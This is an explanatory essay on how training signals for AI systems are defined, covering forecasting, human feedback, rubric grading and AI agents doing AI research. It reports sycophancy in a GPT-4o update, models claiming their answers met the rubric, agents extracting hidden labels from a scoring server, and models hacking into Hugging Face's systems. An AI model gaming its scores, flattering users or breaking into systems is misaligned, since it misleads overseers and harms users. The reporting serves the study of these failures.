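But someone still has to turn each event into a question precise enough to grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* offers $3,000 to the people who contribute most to a set of about 35 questions, or roughly $86 per question. The post gives "Will 2027 be especially hot?" as an example of a poor suggestion, and whether a particular NASA dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record as an example of a good one. Templates can produce hundreds of questions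 a day, but they work best for data already published in a standard form, such as temperatures and prices.

Some forecasting questions are left out of training because their outcomes cannot be determined. Over five days, FutureWorld discarded about 36% of its questions because it could not retrieve their outcomes at the scheduled time. Sources were late, or events had been rescheduled or cancelled. Turtel and colleagues also discarded questions that their resolver could not settle with confidence. The remaining questions are probably not typical. For example, a model that never trains on postponed events has little chance to learn how often events are delayed.

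Turtel and colleagues argue that their resolver's mistakes only add noise, because it never sees the forecasts. This does stop the model from writing answers to sway the resolver, but a consistent mistake would still do harm. If a resolver answered "no" whenever it found no report of an event, the model would learn to predict whether events are reported rather than whether they happen. This supervision is therefore easy to get for events that reliable institutions already record clearly, and hard or impossible to get for others.

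### AI and expert forecasters in late 2026

The best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with human experts on short-term questions by late 2026. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, still outperformed the best language model by a modest margin on a benchmark called ForecastBench.

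In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute described several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, objects that this compares AI with superforecasters' past performance rather than with their current forecasts. The institute had already acknowledged this weakness and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

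Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median forecast and the best AI system, from the company Cassi, came close. Their similar scores on these questions may therefore mean mainly that both stayed near the price.

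Metaculus compares people and AI systems more directly. Both forecast the same questions in the same season, and the AI systems cannot see the experts' answers. The table gives the average score of a team of leading bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
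| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The samples are small. Metaculus based the spring comparison on 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

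These results are weak evidence of how much outcome-based training contributes. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring tournament, ran several commercial research services in parallel and combined forecasts from general-purpose models, according to its developer. The Astral Codex Ten post puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems. Comparisons that hold the model and its tools fixed, as Ye and colleagues' did, are better evidence of the training's effect.

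## Chat assistants trained on human ratings and written principles

People often ask chat assistants for things like advice, explanations and drafts of letters or wedding speeches. No program can compute whether these are good, and no later event settles it the way an election settles whether a forecast was right. Developers therefore rely on people to define success. They collect human ratings of individual answers, or they write down what a good answer should be like and have a model rate answers against that description.

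### How InstructGPT learned from comparisons

Training on ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and trained the assistant in three steps:

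1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning made GPT-3 more likely to answer in the same way.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A separate reward model learned to predict which of two answers people would prefer.
3. The assistant answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in step 1.

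Ranking saves work, because putting nine answers in order settles 36 pairs at once. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts those numbers to fit the contractors' choices through the formula

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. The chance for the answer with the higher reward rises to 73% when the difference is 1 and 88% when it is 2. The loss is the same as in pretraining, applied to the person's actual choice instead of the next token. Only differences between rewards matter, so the comparisons teach the model which of two answers is better, but not whether both are bad.

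Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Other contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. On tasks where an answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

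The labels were noisy. The training contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices, the models predicted other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, about as well as another contractor would have. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the contractors also had to guess what those customers wanted.

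### Over-optimising a learned reward

A reward model only approximates the judgements it learned from. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it, and training makes both kinds of answer more likely.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of selecting answers by a reward model's score. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its preferences. As they selected answers more strongly by a proxy's score, that score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell.

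In the simplest form of selection, best-of-n, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The true gain followed the curve

gain = d (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is ¼, for example, the best choice is to pick from about 147 answers. Picking from 24 million would be no better than taking one at random. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d (α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

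Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in InstructGPT's training, worked much like stopping training early, and it didn't increase the true reward at any given distance from the original model.

Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise that varies just as much, and both follow bell curves. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality. The proxy overestimates high-scoring answers, but true quality still rises with the score. True quality can fall as the score rises only if there is some other kind of error, such as a reward model that has learned to favor detailed answers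 and keeps giving higher scores for more detail well past the point where people would lose patience.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the gain from M comparisons cannot exceed

σ √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of quality among answers and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so training can do no better than find the best relevant one among them. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves slowly. It is about 2.5 standard deviations above average for 100 draws and 3.9 for 10,000.

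They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward followed the predicted curve closely, even when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Under the formula, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. Neither study used human ratings, and people's mistakes may be less random than the added noise.

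### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By 2025, OpenAI was training the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, which covered correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' ratings of answers, and agreement with the Model Spec, its written principles for how models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the choice and weighting of these signals shape the resulting model.

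An update to the GPT-4o model that April added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the model's use of fresher data and of memory, which carries over information from a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval.

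Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. OpenAI launched the model because it gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B test than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

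The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including for mental health. Late on Sunday it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

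The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of evidence the new reward used. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up clicks would probably pass. The expert testers were a more independent check. The new reward's contribution is uncertain because OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update without it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added sycophancy tests to its review process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

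### Written principles in place of ratings

Anthropic's human raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human ratings for harmfulness with about ten plain-language principles, called a constitution.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gives it prompts people had written to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. A prewritten instruction then tells the model to point out anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and the model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the plan.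 The model repeats the critique and rewrite with principles drawn at random, and is then fine-tuned on the final versions.

In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each harmful prompt and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace the contractors' rankings in InstructGPT's second step, and the rest of the training is much the same. People still supply the principles, the provocative prompts, a few worked examples and all the helpfulness comparisons.

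Raters preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. But the raters were instructed to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which the method was designed to produce. The result shows that a model can apply a principle such as "don't help with crimes" to thousands of cases without a person labelling each one. The principles came from the researchers, who describe their selection as fairly ad hoc and think a wider group of people should redevelop them.

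### Models that score their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used one model as both assistant and judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 conversations written by volunteers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model had generated the example scores, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. Training then made the answer with the highest average score more probable relative to the one with the lowest.

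On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the share of the model's answers judged better than GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of self-rewarding and to 20.4% after another. GPT-4 did the judging, so the measured gains depend on another model's ratings. The win rate didn't improve in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, as one would expect from sharpening.

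Despite its name, the loop also used input from people and other models. People wrote the first examples, the rankings used to make the scoring examples, and the scoring scale, which gives one point each for qualities such as relevance and coverage. A separate model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive versions to decide when to stop training.

A judge that stays the same while the assistant improves may eventually stop giving useful feedback. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a proposed remedy, meta-rewarding, in which the model also rates its own verdicts and trains on those ratings. The judge is then no longer fixed, so its verdicts could drift as they did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Proofs that self-rewarding works also need careful reading, because they may rely on rewards that fail in practice. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*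 (2026) uses the log-probability that a model gives its own answer as the reward, and rewards of that kind eventually led to collapse in the mathematics experiments.

### Rubrics written by doctors

A rubric splits the judgement of an answer into separate criteria, and a grader marks each one as met or not. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has rubrics written by physicians for 5,000 medical conversations. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*, each criterion carries positive points for something desirable or negative points for an error, and the score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about allergies and −4 for recommending the wrong dose. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but doesn't ask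 about allergies and recommends the wrong dose scores (5 − 4)/8, or 12.5%.

When developers use such a score as a reward, the model being trained writes the answers and another model grades them against the criteria. People write the criteria and set their weights, unless a model does that too.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using automatically generated rubrics for medical and science questions. They trained a small Qwen model with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, three leading models of early 2026 checked the criteria for which the Qwen model had newly earned credit. During medical training, the share of this credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

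The weak grader typically erred by giving credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. The strong grader made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

Better grading solved only part of the problem. The three checkers compared the medical model trained with the strong grader against the original model. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

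Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the reason is how the criteria award points. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might mislead or ramble. HealthBench's own rubrics are less lopsided, at 76% and 22.5%. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the researchers did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics. The verdicts without a rubric also came from models, but such judges have a known bias towards long answers, which would have favoured the trained model.

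*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that exploited the grader more directly. They learned to claim that their answer was correct or met the rubric, which could earn a high score. One remedy is to make the grader quote the lines that support each point. Another, which *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises, is to leave out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so the model never trains against the same rubric twice.

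### How well model judges agree with experts

Researchers usually report agreement on rubrics as macro-F1, a score that combines how accurately a grader identifies met and unmet criteria. Perfect agreement scores 1, and coin tosses score about 0.5 if half the criteria are met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared grades from GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard grader, with 6,200 grades by physicians and obtained 0.71, the same score HealthBench's developers had reported. Mahmoud and colleagues' three checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.81 against experts in medicine and science. The tests used different material, so the higher scores are only a rough sign of progress.

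Physicians also disagree with one another. In Hisada and colleagues' study, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 criteria, so part of the disagreement between a model and an expert is the ordinary disagreement between experts.

Model judges can also disagree widely. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three strong models from different families grade answers to HealthBench questions, some of which contained planted errors. Each model's grades for a pair of answers showed a win for one, a win for the other or a tie. All three models agreed on only 37.6% of pairs, exactly two agreed on 53.6%, and all three differed on 8.8%. A training run could therefore reward quite different answers depending on which model grades them.

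Judges' bias towards their own work is harder to establish, because a strong model may rate its own answers highly when they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgement of quality from the score a judge gives its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may also pick its own wrong answer to a hard problem simply because it can't tell which answer is right. The fair test is whether it picks its own wrong answers more often than equally wrong answers from a similar model.

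Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text to exclude the effect of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship should remove the bias caused by such labels. Some bias may remain for written answers, where a judge can recognise a familiar style, and the review of earlier work in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) includes findings that judges favour models from their own family, even with rubrics.

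### Who should write the criteria?

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of what people add to a model's judgement. They collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers with a known human preference, including many in which the worse answer was longer or looked more polished. Each judge followed the same procedure to pick the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with one written by human experts who had seen only the question. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

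| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Every judge was 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human-written criteria than with its own. More computation didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics per question instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human-written criteria.

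For example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric gave credit for noticing this and asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. The gap was widest on safety questions, where accuracy was mostly 25–39% for judges using their own rubrics and about 90% for those using human-written ones.

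The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of difficult pairs. The correct choices were human preferences, so criteria written by people have an advantage if they reflect the same outlook as those preferences. The judges date from early 2026 or before, and newer models may write better rubrics. However, the gap for Gemini 3 Pro was only a little smaller than for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

### The limits of human raters

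These examples show several problems with human feedback. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, Anthropic's raters rewarded evasion, and ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery. Raters also get tired, and someone who has read two hundred answers is likely to judge the next one less carefully. The hardest problem to solve is that raters cannot reliably judge work beyond their expertise. A rater with no medical background may prefer the more confident of two diagnoses, and training will then reward confidence.

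Experts are the obvious replacement, but their time is scarce. AI can save some of it, as Hisada and colleagues found when they adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. GPT-5.5 searched the web and drafted Japanese versions of the grading criteria with citations. Specialist physicians adopted the model's proposal for 80.7% of the criteria, kept a plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4% from scratch.

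Two other physicians then reviewed every criterion without knowing where it came from. At least one of them objected to 5.0% of the adopted AI proposals, which is similar to the 6.7% for the specialists' own rewrites and lower than the 14.1% for the plain translations. But the specialists had chosen which proposals to keep, and no comparison group worked without AI, so the figures don't show how much the AI improved their judgement. The model also started from criteria that physicians had already written, which is easier than deciding from scratch what matters in an answer, as the judges in *RubricBench* had to.

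AI can also help people judge answers directly. In AI-assisted critique, a model points out possible flaws, and the person only has to check whether each one is real. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less than either model chooses between them. Both methods depend on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. They can fail if a model can make a false objection convincing enough to fool the person.

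### Errors of fact and differences in values

Expertise and AI assistance can correct raters' errors of fact. If nine out of ten raters believe a drug is safe in pregnancy and it isn't, clinical evidence can show that the majority is wrong, because the drug's safety doesn't depend on their opinion.

Some facts differ from place to place. To adapt HealthBench for Japan, Hisada and colleagues changed the emergency number, the thresholds for high blood pressure and some of the recommended drugs. When they graded the same answers with criteria that had only been translated, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the grading with the same criteria. The overall ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, so it would not have revealed these errors. Someone who knows Japanese medicine can still tell which verdict is right.

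How blunt an assistant should be with a grieving person depends only on what people prefer, unlike a factual question about a drug. Two raters who disagree about it may both be reporting their preferences accurately. Agreement rates such as InstructGPT's 72.6% don't separate this kind of disagreement from mistakes, and more careful raters would reduce only the mistakes.

A single reward model handles differences in people's values badly. Suppose 60% of people prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. By the preference formula, blunt answers get a reward about 0.405 higher. Suppose also that the assistant starts out giving both equally often, and that the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 0.1. The best trade-off between reward and penalty then multiplies the odds of a blunt answer by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The assistant ends up giving blunt answers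 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer gentle answers rarely get them. More ratings would not change this, because every rating was already accurate.

Developers also decide which preferences count. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They describe InstructGPT as matching the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The GPT-4o update raised a related question about which of a single user's preferences should count. A person may enjoy a flattering answer today and wish next month that the assistant had disagreed. OpenAI is choosing between these judgements by planning to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

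OpenAI concluded that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025, and it planned to let users choose among several personalities. That would help with differences over tone, because each person could set the criterion for their own conversations, but not with questions of fact or with requests such as the one about the neighbour's wifi, where the answer also affects someone outside the conversation.

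## AI agents that do AI research

AI companies now use AI agents to help build their models. These agents are models that operate software and carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. A program can check whether an agent's training code runs, and benchmarks can measure whether the resulting model solves more problems. Someone still has to decide which problems the next model should solve and which experiments are worth running.

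### What agents do and what people have kept

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Engineers mostly described what they wanted and reviewed the results, with help from a second Claude system that looks for bugs.

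Agents are strongest when someone has already set the goal and decided how to measure success. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speedups depend on how slow the original code was, so they don't carry over to training real models, but they are a fair way to compare models with each other and with people.

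In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from 1% in March, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and no part of the work ran fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screened each of their actions before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

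OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance deep learning and alignment research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra an automated AI research intern when the company launched it, according to Latent Space. People at OpenAI can still stop training. The company paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

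### How much faster the research goes

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Coding is also only part of research. In July, METR (2026) estimated the overall gain with a standard formula from economics:

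gain in research output = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is ½, the gain is √8, or about 2.8. Variations on the formula gave gains between 2.3 and 2.9. These estimates all assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and that AI helps only with code.

The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. A researcher might build and test five designs instead of thinking longer about one. If coding is half the job and extra code cannot replace any of the other half, coding 8 times faster makes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster (1 / (½ + ½ ÷ 8)), a limit called Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit because people cannot review code as fast as agents write it.

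Making researchers more productive doesn't necessarily speed up model improvement by the same amount, because experiments also need computing power. METR, an evaluation organisation, therefore examined the models themselves for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

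The table gives their estimates of how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with the period before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the figures in the second and third rows.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
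| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 still plausible |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

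METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause but much less sure of the 80%. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was because staff answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain isn't the whole company's.

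The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on tasks that are harder to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because the version Anthropic published leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision by saying the details could show competitors how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

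The main finding still went against some informed expectations. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

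### A weak teacher and a stronger student

Both the training-speed test and METR's index use well-specified tasks. In an experiment at Anthropic, agents worked on an open research problem that people had specified just as precisely.

To study how people could supervise future AI systems that know more than they do, researchers use a weak model in place of the people and a strong model in place of the future system. The weak model labels some examples, the strong model trains on those labels, and the researchers measure how close the strong model comes to the level it would reach with correct labels.

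Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student a Qwen model with 4 billion. Each example contained two chat replies, and the models had to say which was better. The agents never received the true labels. They sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned a score called the performance gap recovered:

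PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) / (result with true labels − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 75% using only the teacher's labels has recovered three-quarters of the gap, for a PGR of 0.75.

The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and read one another's findings on a shared forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. In the example above, students with those scores would be right 79.4% and 64.6% of the time.

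The agents had several advantages over the researchers. They worked for many more hours and were free to invent new methods, while the researchers were adapting existing ones. The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, so they could keep whichever version happened to suit the test data. In some cases they tried many random starting points, kept the model that scored best by chance and used it to train the next one.

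One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, first searched the student's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that consistently separated the two replies. It then used the teacher's labels to determine which side of the pattern meant "better". The method trained the student mainly on examples where the pattern and the teacher agreed, and adjusted the student until its verdict stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. Much of the information needed for the improvement was therefore already in the student, and a poor teacher's labels were enough to make it usable. Another method, which scored 0.62, decided which labels to trust by measuring epiplexity, the learnable structure in data.

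People chose the problem and designed the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that they deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. They also gave each agent a different, rather vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as self-training. These agents recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. Detailed instructions about how to work made the agents perform worse.

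#### Results on other tasks

The researchers next applied the two best methods to new tasks: judging whether mathematical solutions and computer programs were correct. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programs, still twice the score of the best method tuned by people. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on programs. This method relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

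Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The model improved by half a percentage point, within the range of chance. They tested only one method, and they suspect the result was poor because they used a simple way of drawing out the larger model's preferences. But they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. The 0.97 result is good evidence that agents can search for methods efficiently when they have a score to guide them, but it is only weak evidence that those methods will help train leading models.

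Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others extracted true labels from the server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose or fell. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, which required checking methods as well as scores.

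The server could calculate the PGR because someone had already collected the true answers. The experiment imitates a future in which people supervise a system that knows more than they do. Those people would have no true answers for the hardest cases, so they would have to trust that methods developed on problems with known answers still work.

### Judging whether an idea is sound

Most research has no server that returns a score within minutes, so researchers have to judge whether a large experiment's design could answer the question before they run it. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 machine-learning research proposals. They reconstructed the proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference in the field, and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores.

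All twelve leading models showed what Ho and colleagues call a pervasive optimism bias. Under ordinary instructions, they frequently rated unsound proposals as sound. Telling them to be much more critical mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, rejecting sound proposals. Harsher instructions thus made the models stricter without greatly improving their ability to tell good proposals from bad ones.

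The labels are also limited, because the reviewers judged complete papers and some flaws appear only in the results. Ho and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as a test of the soundness visible in a proposal. The models date from May 2026 or earlier. The direction of the error still matters for an automated research loop, because an agent that approves its own weak designs wastes computing power on them. If the design is faulty enough, the experiment may appear to confirm a wrong idea.

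Anthropic's evidence suggests that this kind of judgement is improving. The company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which an employee had taken a detour, such as following the wrong lead about why a training run kept crashing. Models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the employee's step and the proposal. It preferred proposals from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview in April 2026 64% of the time.

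Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so these percentages do not mean that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments when the researcher's step was already strong, the judge rated the models' proposals as better only about 20% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposed steps, so the judge's ratings depended on where it predicted they would have led.

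An agent might also prefer its own findings to better human work, just as the model judges described earlier gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. In a loop where agents decide which findings to build on, they would then discard the better work and continue from their own.

### Choosing which questions deserve work

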